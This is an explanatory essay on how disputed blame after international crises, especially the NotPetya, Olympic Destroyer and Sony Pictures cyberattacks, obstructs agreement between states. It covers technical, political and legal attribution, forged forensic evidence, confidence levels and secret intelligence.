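# Disputed blame after international crises and how it obstructs agreement

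## How a disaster becomes a dispute over blame

Attribution is the work of establishing who or what caused an event and who is responsible for it. States argue about attribution after cyberattacks, epidemics, chemical attacks, assassinations and the loss of airliners, because the cause is often hidden at first and the suspect is often another government. The same governments usually have to negotiate how to prevent the next such event while the accusation is still unresolved. It is unclear whether disputed blame itself prevents agreement or mostly reflects a rivalry that would have prevented agreement anyway.

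### From shock to stalemate

These disputes tend to follow a similar order. After a disaster, officials have to respond while the evidence is still incomplete. One government accuses another, which denies the charge or makes one of its own. The two sides then argue over who may investigate and on what terms, and talks on common rules stall.

Governments rarely wait for complete evidence before they act. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) lists several events after which leaders made serious decisions while the perpetrator's identity was still disputed. They include the August 2013 chemical attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta, the loss of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 (MH17) over eastern Ukraine in 2014, and the kidnapping of three Israeli teenagers that set off the 2014 Gaza war, none of which anyone immediately claimed.

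Martha Finnemore and Duncan Hollis report in *Beyond Naming and Shaming* (2020) that states accused of cyberattacks by other states uniformly deny the charge or decline to comment, and do not change their behaviour. Some also challenge the evidence and the accuser. When NATO blamed China for the Hafnium hacking campaign, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that the American technical details did not amount to a complete chain of evidence, and called the United States the world's largest source of cyberattacks. Kuehn (2023), who cites that reply, traces such rejections to the lack of any evidentiary standard that both sides have accepted. An accused government can therefore always say that the proof is insufficient.

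Disputes over investigators are often about the mandate, the written terms that say what an international inquiry may examine and whether it may name a culprit. A government that expects a bad result has good reason to narrow the mandate or block the inquiry, as Russia did in 2015 when it vetoed a United Nations tribunal for MH17. There is no established international investigator for cyberattacks, though companies and think tanks have proposed one. The legal scholar Eichensehr (2020) thinks such a body should supplement, not replace, the present patchwork of governments, firms and researchers, because having many attributors, rather than one, is more likely to strengthen defences, deter attacks and keep cyberspace stable. Her argument is a good one for getting the facts right, but it helps less when an accused state distrusts every attributor.

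### Four things that may be unknown

People speak of finding out "who did it" as if that were one question. There are at least four:

1. Was the event natural or man-made?
2. If people caused it, did they mean to?
3. Which people did it?
4. Did a state stand behind them?

The argument over the origin of Covid-19 is mainly about whether nature or people caused it. This question doesn't arise with malware, which people make.

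Intent is hard to establish because a person can act on purpose without intending the result. *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) gives the example of Robert Morris, who in 1988 released one of the first internet worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer). Morris said in court that he wanted to measure the size of the network, but a bug in the spreading mechanism made the worm highly disruptive. The paper also cites Stuxnet, malware aimed at Iran's nuclear programme that spread to numerous computers in the United States. Its sabotage routine did not run there, but companies still spent millions of dollars removing the malware.

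Investigators can identify an attacker without knowing whether a state sent him. Rid and Buchanan give the example of the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo in June 1914. Everyone soon knew that Gavrilo Princip had fired the shots, but not whether he was an agent of the Serbian state, which was the question that mattered for war or peace. Conversely, a government can be confident that a foreign military carried out an attack before it can name a single officer involved.

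States can be involved in cyberattacks to different degrees. Egloff and Smeets reproduce a ten-step scale by Jason Healey, a specialist in cyber conflict. It starts with a state that will help stop an attack by private hackers. Later steps include states that know about the hackers and do nothing, encourage them as a matter of policy, or order them to act. At the far end are states that use their own cyber forces, sometimes with outside hackers integrated into them. The looser the tie between the state and the hackers, the easier it is for the state to deny involvement and the weaker the case for accusing anyone. International law sets its own thresholds for state responsibility, which do not always match those a victim would choose.

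### Technical, political and legal attribution

Much confusion comes from using one word for three decisions that different people take, for different purposes and on different evidence.

| Kind | Question | Who decides | How sure they must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical attribution | What caused the event, with what tool, and which actor used it? | Forensic investigators in government agencies, security firms and universities | No fixed threshold; analysts may give a level of confidence |
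| Political attribution | Should the government name a culprit, publicly or in private? | Ministers or heads of government | As sure as the government itself thinks necessary |
| Legal attribution | Does the conduct count as the act of a state under the law of state responsibility? | An international court or tribunal, if a state brings a claim that it can hear | The court or tribunal sets the standard |

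Technical attribution works from physical or digital evidence. For cyberattacks, Rid and Buchanan divide the work into levels. Analysts first ask how the intrusion worked, then what the attack as a whole looked like and what sort of attacker would build it, and finally who is responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from one level to the next. Analysts can often use traces on the victim's machines to work out how the attacker got in, but they can only form and test hypotheses about motive. Forged traces can mislead them at any level. Rid and Buchanan conclude that attribution is a matter of degree and that the political stakes shape how far a government pursues it. An intrusion that does no obvious damage may never get a full investigation.

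Political attribution is deciding what to do with a finding. Egloff and Smeets define the public form as disclosing information that ties malicious activity to a machine, a specific perpetrator or the adversary ultimately responsible. A government can also confront the adversary privately, or tell nobody outside a small circle. It may go public to establish a rule of behaviour, deter attacks, make the attacker rebuild its tools, get network owners to patch their systems, bring allies together, or win credit and budgets for its intelligence agencies. It may stay silent because disclosure would reveal how it knows. The choice also depends on its relationship with the attacker, since allied governments routinely hack each other, mostly for espionage. Whether a government makes an accusation is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence it has. The German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung,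 in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, also found that states gave a level of confidence or likelihood in only a few instances.

Legal attribution is a narrower question. Even if an act is attributed to a state, the state is legally responsible only if the act also broke one of its obligations. Attribution is simple in law if the culprits belong to the state's own armed forces, but the test is much stricter if they are a private group. Criminal indictments are different because prosecutors charge individuals and must prove their guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A conviction would not by itself make a state answerable to another state.

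### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, malware that researchers later named NotPetya spread from Ukraine around the world. It looked like ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files and demands payment to restore them, but its purpose was destruction. Maurer (2018), in *No Meeting of Minds in Munich Over Cyberattacks*, put the losses of the drug company Merck and the shipping company Maersk at $300 million each. Heritage Valley, a health system in Pennsylvania, lost the use of its most critical computers for about a week and its administrative ones for almost a month. The Slovak security firm ESET estimated that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine.

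The technical investigation moved quickly. Within three days, ESET (2017) had connected the outbreak to a group it called TeleBots, which had links to the hackers behind the Ukrainian power cuts of December 2015. *The MeDoc Connection*, by Cisco's threat research arm Talos, explained how the attackers got in. Talos, which had helped with the response on site, found that they had used stolen credentials to manipulate the update server of M.E.Doc, a financial program popular among Ukrainian businesses, so that it forwarded connections to a machine they controlled. The outbreak began at companies where TeleBots had used this route to install a backdoor. Ukraine's cyber police counted more than 2,000 affected companies in that country alone.

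ESET did not speculate about nation states. In a later post, ESET (2018) gave as one reason that security researchers often use a group's name simply as a label for a cluster of similar malware and other technical indicators. It also judged that the worldwide spread was most probably unintended collateral damage. If that is right, the attack on Ukraine was deliberate but the harm to nearly everybody else was accidental.

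Ukraine's security services blamed Russia first, as The Moscow Times (2018) noted. About half a year later, on 15 February 2018, the British government did the same, and the White House followed within hours. The Cipher Brief listed similar statements from Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and Denmark also made one. The governments issued separate statements, but the timing was plainly coordinated, and Maurer saw a significant shift in states' willingness to accuse another state together.

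The notes to the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* record the move from technical to political attribution. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority, assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible. Based on that assessment "and the broader context", the government then judged that the Kremlin was responsible. Forensic analysis could not supply that context. The judgement may still be right, since a military seldom acts wholly on its own, but the uncertainty that Rid and Buchanan describe enters at this step, which readers outside government cannot check. According to The Washington Times (2018), the Kremlin replied that it "categorically denies the allegations".

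The White House had promised "international consequences" for NotPetya, and the United States later brought criminal charges. On 15 October 2020 a federal grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, over NotPetya and other operations. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), prosecutors accused four of the six of developing components of NotPetya and put the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion. The department listed "Telebots", the name ESET had used in June 2017, among researchers' names for the group, which linked that name to specific officers and a military unit.

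The indictment charged six men, not Russia. The Department of Justice said that the charges were only accusations and that the defendants were presumed innocent. All six lived in Russia, and no jury will test the evidence unless one of them comes before an American court. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) treats the indictment as having resolved the technical attribution, which is more than the department claimed. The paper is right, though, that no public record documents who authorised a weapon that would spread by itself beyond Ukraine.

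Legal attribution hardly began. The British minister spoke of a continued disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty but named no rule of international law that Russia had broken. A legal researcher at NATO's cyber centre said in 2017 that the attack could count as a violation of sovereignty, according to the Kyiv Post's *NATO researcher says NotPetya malware attacks warrant retaliation*. Yet no state appears to have brought a claim against Russia over NotPetya under the law of state responsibility. This fits Finnemore and Hollis's observation that states do not invoke international law when they complain about each other's cyber operations.

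Technical attribution of NotPetya largely succeeded, and at least six Western governments joined in the political attribution, but no one tried legal attribution. This is striking because attributing the attack to Russia might have been the easy part of a legal case. If the indictment is accurate, serving military officers carried out the attack, so no one would need to argue about how closely Russia controlled a private gang. The harder questions were which obligation the attack had breached, which court could hear the case, and how much secret intelligence the claimant would have to reveal. Whether the world "knows" who was behind NotPetya therefore depends on which kind of attribution is meant.

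### Obstacle or symptom

There are two broad explanations for why disputes over blame, such as the one over NotPetya, go together with failure to agree on rules, and they lead to different advice.

On one account, disputed blame itself obstructs agreement because negotiators need some shared facts. A rule against attacks on hospitals or power grids means little if the parties cannot agree whether one has just taken place or who was responsible. Florian Egloff's *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia* (2020), which examines NotPetya and two other incidents, describes how public attributions enter a heavily contested information environment and leave behind "fractured narratives of a shared past". Blame also changes the meaning of a concession. If an accused government opens its laboratories, pays compensation or signs a treaty drafted in response to the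 event, audiences at home and abroad may read this as a confession. The accuser worries that a deal will look like a pardon. This mechanism is plausible but hard to document, because governments seldom explain in public why they refused to give way.

Mistaken blame could do even more damage. Edwards and three co-authors (2017) built a game-theoretic model in which a victim decides how to respond to an attack without being sure who the attacker is or how vulnerable the suspect would be to blame. They used it to identify when peace is stable, when a victim does better to tolerate an attack, and when an accident or a mischievous third party can undermine the peace. In this more precise version of the obstacle account, two states that would have kept the peace may fail to because one wrongly blames the other. The historical cases in the paper illustrate the model but do not measure how often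 this happens.

On the other account, disputed blame is a symptom of rivalry. Governments that distrust each other, want different rules and compete for advantage also disagree about who did what. In the NotPetya case, talks on cyber rules failed before the joint accusation, so the accusation cannot have caused the failure. The main forum for those talks, a UN group of governmental experts, had issued consensus reports in 2010, 2013 and 2015. It failed to reach consensus in June 2017, the month of the attack and some eight months before Britain and the United States accused Russia. Maurer attributes the collapse to long-standing conflicts of view. Russia and China wanted "information security", which includes control over content, while Western governments wanted "cybersecurity", which leaves content out and treats it as a human rights matter. Diplomats had obscured the difference by condemning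 the "malicious use" of technology without defining "malicious".

The dates do not entirely rule out disputed blame as a cause of the talks' failure. Maurer also writes that Russia's interference in the 2016 American election made this difference prominent, and Russia was accused of that interference and denied it. That earlier dispute may have contributed to the failure even if the one over NotPetya did not. But the experts agreed on their three consensus reports after Estonia had blamed Russia for the 2007 attacks on its networks, so an open accusation did not make agreement impossible then.

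It is also hard to tell from counting cases whether public accusations obstruct agreement, because governments choose whom to accuse. Egloff and Smeets explain that a government's relationship with the suspect affects that choice. If governments name rivals and deal quietly with friends, public accusations will be associated with failed negotiations even if the accusations do no harm.

Some accusations may even help states reach agreement. In the online law journal Jotwell, Eichensehr highlights Finnemore and Hollis's idea that an accusation can also be a proposal, perhaps only implied, that nobody should do this sort of thing. Other states then accept the proposal, narrow it or reject it. Over years, such exchanges could lead to a norm or law. In February 2018 the accusers reached a kind of agreement with one another, but not with Russia.

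If disputed blame obstructs agreement, talks should falter after an accusation and recover once both sides accept a common version of events. If it is a symptom of rivalry, talks should already be in trouble when the accusation comes, better evidence should change nobody's position, and rivals should still reach agreements during the dispute when both stand to gain. The timing of the NotPetya dispute fits the second explanation, but Russia and the West were quarrelling about so much else by 2017 that this case alone cannot show which explanation is right. The most useful cases are those in which the rivalry stayed much the same while the facts became clearer, or in which a government signed an agreement with the state it was accusing.

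## Tracing a cyberattack, and how the trail can be forged

The facts about the cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics became much clearer, while the rivalry behind the dispute stayed about the same. On 9 February, around the opening ceremony in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware knocked out display monitors, Wi-Fi and the Games' website. Spectators could not print their tickets, and some seats stayed empty. Over the next few weeks, analysts variously linked the malware, which they called Olympic Destroyer, to North Korea, China and Russia. The attackers had planted clues to cause this confusion.

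### Six layers of evidence

Investigators start with the victim's machines, where copies of the malware and logs of logins and connections show how the attack worked. Olympic Destroyer was a worm that stole passwords from each computer and used them to reach its neighbours. It also started a "wiper", which destroyed files on shared drives for an hour and then left the computer unable to restart. Each new copy carried the passwords and machine names that earlier copies had gathered. In *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, the Russian security firm Kaspersky used this data to trace the outbreak to at least three starting points: the IT contractor Atos, ski resort hotels and the Games' own server. At one hotel the worm started on the server that ran the ski lifts, which the attackers had evidently chosen for effect. This evidence doesn't identify the attackers, who can also erase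 or alter logs, and Olympic Destroyer cleared them. Victims often don't share the evidence that remains. Other researchers did not know about the hotel because it had not shared its samples.

Analysts next compare the code with known malware. Programmers reuse their own work, so a close match suggests the same author, but anyone can copy public code. The Israeli firm Intezer Labs found that Olympic Destroyer shared 18.5% of its code with a tool used by APT3, a hacking group linked to China. Cisco Talos pointed out that the APT3 tool was based on Mimikatz, a password-stealing program that anyone can download. Talos also found that Olympic Destroyer, like a wiper used by Bluenoroff, overwrote only the first 4,096 bytes of large files. Bluenoroff is an offshoot of the Lazarus Group, which most analysts believe is North Korean. The similarity was a better clue, but other researchers had already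 published a description of the Bluenoroff wiper, so an impostor could have imitated it. Olympic Destroyer also contained unused pieces of a public version of EternalBlue, an exploit that NotPetya used. Talos thought the attackers had probably planted this code to mislead analysts, though it may have been left over from an abandoned feature.

The third layer is infrastructure, meaning the servers, domain names and accounts behind the attack. It is most useful when a group reuses a server or pays for one in a way that identifies a person. Kaspersky followed the hotel's network logs to a server in Argentina. A Bulgarian reseller had sold it to a customer with an encrypted email account, who connected from an address in Norway. That address belonged to NordVPN, a service that hides its users' location and accepts bitcoin. A connected domain name had a Swedish registration address and an email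 contact that also appeared on a small network in Kazakhstan, where the trail ended. Attackers can also use an address that incriminates somebody else. According to the South China Morning Post's *Russia 'hacked the Olympics'* (2018), American officials said that the hackers had used North Korean internet addresses. For similar reasons, Malik and colleagues note, an attack's origin in government infrastructure is usually not enough evidence against that government under the Tallinn Manual, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations.

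Working hours and language are weaker evidence. Kaspersky charted when the attackers ran programs on one machine and found they were busiest outside Korean office hours. This could reflect their own time zone or a wish to avoid notice. The same hours would fit every country in a band of longitude, and anyone can work at night. Language traces, such as comments in the code or the grammar of a fraudulent email, are easy to plant. Kaspersky had reported a year earlier that Lazarus itself left clues pointing to Russia in attacks on banks.

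Investigators also consider motive. Russia had an obvious grievance, because the International Olympic Committee had banned its team over doping and barred its athletes from competing under their own flag. North Korea had less reason to sabotage a ceremony that Kim Jong-un's sister attended. But motive mainly narrows the list of suspects, and a competent forger will frame someone who seems to have one. The attackers' restraint was also hard to explain, since they held administrator accounts and could have done far more damage. Kaspersky speculated that they might have been testing a weapon, sending a secret signal or practising deception.

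The last layer consists of intercepted communications, informants and access to the attacker's own networks. Herbert Lin, a specialist in cyber policy, lists this intelligence alongside forensics, history and geopolitics as sources for attribution. It can show who gave the order, which forensic traces rarely do. It is also harder to fake, since a forger would have to deceive several independent sources at once. Still, informants lie, and governments feed false information to eavesdroppers. Its great weakness is that outsiders cannot examine it. Talos noted that the organisations holding such evidence may be the least likely to share it.

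### The forged header

The strongest evidence against North Korea was forged. When Microsoft's standard tools build a Windows program, they add a block of data called the Rich header to the file. It lists the tools used, their versions, and how many components each produced. Microsoft has never officially documented the header, and few attackers would think to change it. On 13 February, four days after the attack, Kaspersky found that the Rich header in Olympic Destroyer's wiper was identical to one in Bluenoroff malware. The header matched no other file, harmless or malicious, that the firm knew of.

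Some of Kaspersky's researchers thought this too good to be true, because neither the motive nor the habits fit Lazarus. Lazarus protected its hidden components with passwords of 30 or more characters and kept those passwords out of the malware, whereas Olympic Destroyer used "123" and stored it inside the file. The researchers therefore checked the header against the program and found that somebody had copied it from a Bluenoroff file. The header listed Visual Studio 6, a set of Microsoft development tools from 1998. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when version 6 came out, and it contained start-up code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. When the researchers built a near-identical program with the 2010 tools, its header was completely different, listing 58 components compiled from the C language where the original listed 11.

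Kaspersky also found a version of the wiper that the attackers seem to have built in a hurry. Its time stamp is 10:42 on 9 February, less than two hours after the attack on the hotels, and it shut computers down at once instead of waiting an hour. Its header was genuine. Attackers can falsify time stamps too, but a genuine header in one copy and a borrowed one in another are unlikely to be an accident.

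Exposing the forgery did not establish who was behind it. Kaspersky observed that a Russian-speaking group called Sofacy had used NordVPN and the same hosting service before, but it could not rule out an attempt to frame Sofacy. Anonymous American officials had already blamed the GRU, specifically its Main Centre for Special Technologies, about two weeks after the attack. Kaspersky dismissed press reports of this kind as rumour because they contained nothing verifiable.

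The officials' account became a formal accusation in October 2020. In the indictment that also covered NotPetya, the U.S. Department of Justice accused two officers of that unit, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, of developing components of Olympic Destroyer, and three of their colleagues of preparing fraudulent emails aimed at people connected with the Games. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) accused the same unit, also known as Unit 74455, of disguising itself as North Korean and Chinese hackers. Sofacy is not among the nine other names it listed for the unit. If the charges are right, the public forensic evidence had pointed to the right country but the wrong group, and the officials' claim, which nobody could check, was accurate.

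The Business Standard's *US, Britain call out Russian hacking spree, cyberattacks against Olympics* reported that Moscow had repeatedly denied the allegations. Russia's position was the same in 2020 as in 2018, although the case against it had become much more detailed. This fits the view that disputed blame reflects rivalry more than uncertainty, but the support is limited because a guilty government loses almost nothing by denying blame and no court has tested the evidence.

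### What "high confidence" means

Analysts usually attach a level of confidence to their findings. Sophos, a security firm, uses typical definitions. High confidence means sound reasoning, consistent reporting from several good sources, few gaps and little sign of deception. Moderate confidence means the information is plausible and credibly sourced but not well enough corroborated. Low confidence generally means the evidence is thin or doubtful. Sophos adds that even a high-confidence judgement may be wrong.

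These words describe the evidence behind an estimate, not the odds. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, give the example of an analyst who puts a candidate's chance of winning at 50%. She may have rigorously studied a close race, or she may know nothing about it. The probability is the same, but only the first estimate deserves much confidence.

The distinction mattered in 2007, when American intelligence officials suspected that a building in Syria was a nuclear reactor. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, recalled telling President George W. Bush that it was of course part of a weapons programme. But he could not find the programme's other parts, so he could offer that judgement only with low confidence. Bush decided that this was too weak a basis for a strike. A newspaper reader who saw "low confidence" would probably have concluded that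 the CIA doubted the claim, though its director was almost certain of it.

Intelligence agencies have contributed to the confusion over confidence levels. A National Intelligence University study, released by the US government in 2024 but covering information only up to April 2019, traces much of it to a 2007 directive that required analysts to state their confidence but did not define the term. Agencies then adopted different criteria, and "moderate" became something of a default. Senior readers were confused when one sentence gave both a likelihood and a confidence level, so in 2013 a senior official told analysts to separate them. According to the study, it is nonsensical to say that an invasion is almost certain but that one has low confidence in the forecast. Yet Hayden told Bush something very similar about the reactor, and his reasoning made sense. Specialists evidently disagree about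 which combinations are possible.

Readers may be better at weighing such judgments than this record suggests. When Friedman and Zeckhauser gave national security professionals decisions to evaluate, the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and the likely effect of new information each influenced their answers separately. In its October 2020 statement, the British government gave both a confidence level and a probability, expressing high confidence that Unit 74455 had "almost certainly (95%+)" carried out the attacks it listed. When a statement gives only one of the two, the accused government and everyone else must guess the other.

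### Days for leaders, months for investigators

Leaders seldom have time to wait for a judgement like that. In Pyeongchang the closing ceremony was 16 days after the opening one, and some American officials feared that Russia would disrupt it as well. Kaspersky presented its evidence of the forgery on 8 March, almost four weeks after the attack. The British government gave dates for several operations by Unit 74455 and for its own public accusations, which makes it possible to work out the delays:

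| Operation | Date | Britain blamed the GRU | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackEnergy, Ukrainian power cut | December 2015 | February 2020 | 50 months |
| Industroyer, Kyiv power cut | December 2016 | February 2020 | 38 months |
| NotPetya | June 2017 | February 2018 | 8 months |
| BadRabbit ransomware | October 2017 | October 2018 | 12 months |
| Olympic Destroyer | February 2018 | October 2020 | 32 months |
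| Attack on the British Foreign Office | March 2018 | October 2018 | 7 months |
| Attacks on Georgian websites | October 2019 | February 2020 | 4 months |

A government may know who was responsible long before it chooses to say so, so the delays don't only reflect how long the forensic work takes. But much of that work is slow. Investigators need cooperation from victims, server companies and foreign police. In the Olympic case, prosecutors spent more than two years investigating, with help from South Korea, Ukraine, Georgia, New Zealand and Britain. Investigators also have to rule out forgery, which at Kaspersky meant checking each feature by hand.

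First accusations therefore tend to rest on the earliest available evidence, often a resemblance in the code or an existing suspicion of a rival. Attackers can easily exploit both. Intezer announced that it had found Chinese links on 12 February, three days after the attack on the Olympic Games. Microsoft said that it had found another exploit associated with NotPetya in the malware, but retracted this a couple of days later. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* was more careful and did not name a culprit. Governments may have more evidence but still publish little of it. In the summer of 2016, private firms blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee. The US government did the same on 7 October, in a statement that, according to *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*, provided no evidence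 for its assessment.

Early mistakes do lasting harm because, as Talos warned, a guilty government might cite an innocent third party's false conclusions to deny an attack. The Cipher Brief suggests that this deniability may be the main purpose of a false flag, an operation built to make someone else look responsible. Intelligence services can look beyond the forensic traces, but the public cannot, and its doubts weaken the will to respond. By this measure the Olympic forgery did not fail as completely as American officials claimed when they announced the charges, according to SecureWorld.

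Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) noted that a mistaken American accusation against North Korea might have led to sanctions or war. The leaders of the two Koreas met in April 2018, little more than two months after the attack, and a false accusation in February could have made that meeting much harder to arrange. Disputed blame might then have prevented an agreement that the two rivals were otherwise able to reach. No government appears to have been fooled by the forgery, so this harm remained hypothetical.

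### Better tracing, fewer traces

Investigators have become better at naming culprits. The American indictment specifies which officer allegedly worked on which component, far more detail than the unexplained accusation of 2016 gave. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung found that official accusations had become more specific and better coordinated, and mentioned technical evidence slightly more often. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) reviews eleven operations and finds comparatively strong technical attribution in all of them but almost no legal consequences. However, it includes only operations that somebody had already attributed to a state, so it cannot show how many attackers were never identified.

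Malik and colleagues, several of whom also wrote that review, argue that a finding should rest on independent clues that point the same way, none of which would be enough alone. This rule is sensible, but the clues need to be good. For NotPetya they list reuse of Mimikatz, reuse of wiper code from the same group's earlier operations, and an overlap with servers from a 2016 intrusion. The first is nearly worthless, since Mimikatz also misleadingly tied Olympic Destroyer to China. The other two are much stronger evidence.

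Lin points out that attackers can never be sure of staying hidden, and a forgery adds to their risk because investigators may detect it. Leaving less evidence is often safer. Olympic Destroyer spread partly through PsExec, a legitimate Microsoft tool for running programs on other computers. An intruder who relies entirely on stolen passwords and the victim's own software, a method known as "living off the land", may leave no distinctive malware to compare. Malik and colleagues therefore give a weak rating to the public technical evidence on Volt Typhoon, a campaign against American infrastructure that Washington attributes to China. Investigators can still trace such an intruder through intelligence and the infrastructure used in the attack, but the case then depends more on evidence that governments are reluctant to publish.

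## Accusations that rest on secret evidence

Governments hold back their best evidence mainly because publishing it can destroy the source. If a government quotes a foreign ministry's intercepted message to prove an accusation, the ministry will look for the leak and close it, and the next attack will be harder to trace. If the government publishes nothing, outsiders have to take its word, and the ones it most needs to persuade usually trust it least.

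How much evidence a government must publish depends on whom it needs to convince. In *Attack Attribution and Cyber Conflict*, the security specialist Schneier says that convincing oneself, the accused and the public require different levels of evidence. A government can satisfy itself with secret material and show some of it privately to the accused. It needs public evidence if it wants voters to support retaliation, or neutral states to vote for an inquiry or a new rule.

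### The disclosure dilemma

In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, a study of this problem in nuclear politics, Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that states often want to reveal what they know about another state's violations but fear exposing how they know it. Their remedy is for governments to pass the intelligence to an international organisation that can analyse it and act on it without circulating it widely. This argument is unusual because scholars have generally valued such organisations for making information public.

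Carnegie and Carson tested their argument on new data about intelligence disclosures and on all known cases of nuclear proliferation. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. As the agency became better at protecting intelligence, member states shared more with it, and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. Carnegie and Carson attribute both changes to the agency's improved ability to protect intelligence. Their explanation is more convincing for the increase in sharing, because many other things affect whether a state builds a secret facility.

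States that supply secret tips to international organisations gain quiet influence, and the secrecy conflicts with the openness these organisations profess. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, also sees risks for both the spy agencies and the inspectors, though he considers sharing intelligence critical to verifying arms control. An inspectorate that acts on one member's tips may look like that member's instrument. The IAEA has a partial defence, because its inspectors use tips only to decide where to look, and can then ask to visit the site and gather their own evidence. After a cyberattack, nobody can inspect the suspect's computers in this way.

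Governments may stay silent about a violation to protect the rules as well as their sources. Carnegie and Carson's *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* argues that publicising violations often weakens the rules, because it reveals how common cheating is and makes the cheats look more threatening. Enforcers who understand this publicise selectively. This argument is in tension with Finnemore and Hollis's idea that an accusation can help create a norm. Both may be right, since a first accusation can announce a rule, while repeated accusations without consequences show that nobody enforces it.

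Secrecy also affects the accuser's own public. Schulzke (2018), in *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty*, argues that citizens who cannot judge the evidence rely at first on a narrow range of elite accounts and blame familiar enemies. Over time, he argues, the uncertainty encourages conspiracy theories and makes it harder to hold governments to account. If he is right, a government can easily win support at first for accusing an old rival, but may struggle to keep that support later.

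### Sony Pictures, 2014

On 24 November 2014, hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace attacked Sony Pictures Entertainment, disabling thousands of its computers. They published private correspondence and salaries, and later threatened cinemas that planned to show *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to assassinate the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un. On 19 December, the FBI blamed the North Korean government. According to the New York Times article *N.S.A. Breached North Korean Networks Before Sony Attack, Officials Say* (2015), the United States had never before explicitly accused another government of a cyberattack on American targets.

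The FBI's statement, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation*, gave three technical grounds:

- The malware resembled other malware that the FBI attributed to North Korea, including in specific lines of code.
- Internet addresses associated with North Korea had communicated with addresses written into the malware.
- The tools resembled those used in a March 2013 attack on South Korean banks and media, which the FBI also blamed on North Korea.

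The FBI said it could not share everything because it had to protect "sensitive sources and methods".

Many security specialists were unconvinced. In *Why I still dont think it's likely that North Korea hacked Sony*, Marc Rogers (2014) examined the FBI's grounds one by one. Criminals sell, leak and reuse malware, he wrote, and the evidence tying the older attacks to North Korea was thin. Of the seven internet addresses he discussed, six appeared to belong to public proxies, machines anyone can use to hide their location, in countries from Bolivia to Thailand. Spammers and ordinary criminals had used them too. He also thought the FBI had counted the same resemblance twice, as its first ground and its third. Rogers concluded that the evidence neither implicated North Korea nor ruled it out, though he suspected someone with a grudge against Sony.

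The head of the security firm Norse went further, saying that North Korea was "unequivocally" not responsible for the Sony hack, according to Military.com's *Experts* (2014). That was at least as overconfident as anything the FBI had said. A Los Angeles Times column, *The Sony hack* (2014), observed that the official story suited Sony's executives, since nobody could expect them to withstand such a powerful enemy. The American account shifted slightly ten days after the FBI's statement, when an official close to the investigation said that North Korea had probably hired foreign hackers for part of the work, according to Reuters's *U.S. suspects North Korea had help attacking Sony Pictures* (2014).

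In *Did North Korea Really Attack Sony?*, Schneier (2014) noted that the FBI had based its conclusion only "in part" on the clues it published, which left room for classified evidence. Two weeks later, in *The Government Must Show Us the Evidence That North Korea Attacked Sony* (2015), he argued that the United States gains from claiming that it can always identify an attacker, because other governments may then hesitate to attack. The certainty in an official statement is therefore weak evidence, since Washington would have reason to sound sure even if it had doubts.

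The FBI's director, James Comey, then released a little more evidence, saying that the hackers had been "sloppy" and had sometimes connected directly from internet addresses that only North Koreans used. Sceptics answered that hackers could fake their location. A fuller explanation came from anonymous officials. On 18 January 2015 The New York Times reported that since 2010 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had broken into the Chinese networks that connect North Korea to the outside world. With help from South Korea and other allies, it had also entered North Korea's own networks and planted software to track the country's hackers. The officials said this evidence had been critical in persuading President Obama to make the accusation. They had kept it secret for fear of exposing their methods.

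The story showed another drawback of disclosure. When a government reveals how much it can see, it also has to explain what it missed, and the story raised the question of why nobody had warned Sony. Two officials said that the NSA should have been able to see the first fraudulent emails in early September, but that the emails had not looked unusual.

That September, Schneier (2015) wrote in *Good Article on the Sony Attack* that he now believed North Korea was responsible. He credited an article about the American government's reaction, and a passage that a reader quoted from it matches the Times report. Schneier had still not seen the underlying evidence, but learning how the government could have known convinced him. The reader was not persuaded, because the officials were anonymous and he thought the government had used the newspaper before.

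In September 2018, almost four years after the attack, prosecutors released evidence that outsiders could examine, in a criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged in Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyberattacks* summarises the complaint. Investigators had traced a network of connected email and social media accounts. Some aliases and accounts from the Sony attack were used again in 2016 and 2017 to email American defence contractors, and the accounts were at times accessed from North Korean IP addresses. Malware in those emails contained a distinctive data table also found in the malware used against Sony. Because the hackers had reused accounts and code, prosecutors could publish a case without describing the NSA's access. Researchers can compare the code, but they still have to trust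 investigators about the account records, and no court has tested the charges.

If the charges are right, the sceptics were wrong about the culprit but largely right that the FBI's published evidence did not prove its case. North Korea denied the attack and offered to help investigate it, and none of the later disclosures seems to have changed its position. Evidence can only persuade others, because a guilty government already knows what it did.

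### Why listeners remember Iraq

Schneier and Risk Based Security, one of the firms that doubted the FBI, both wanted proof because the American government had been wrong about Iraq despite its certainty.

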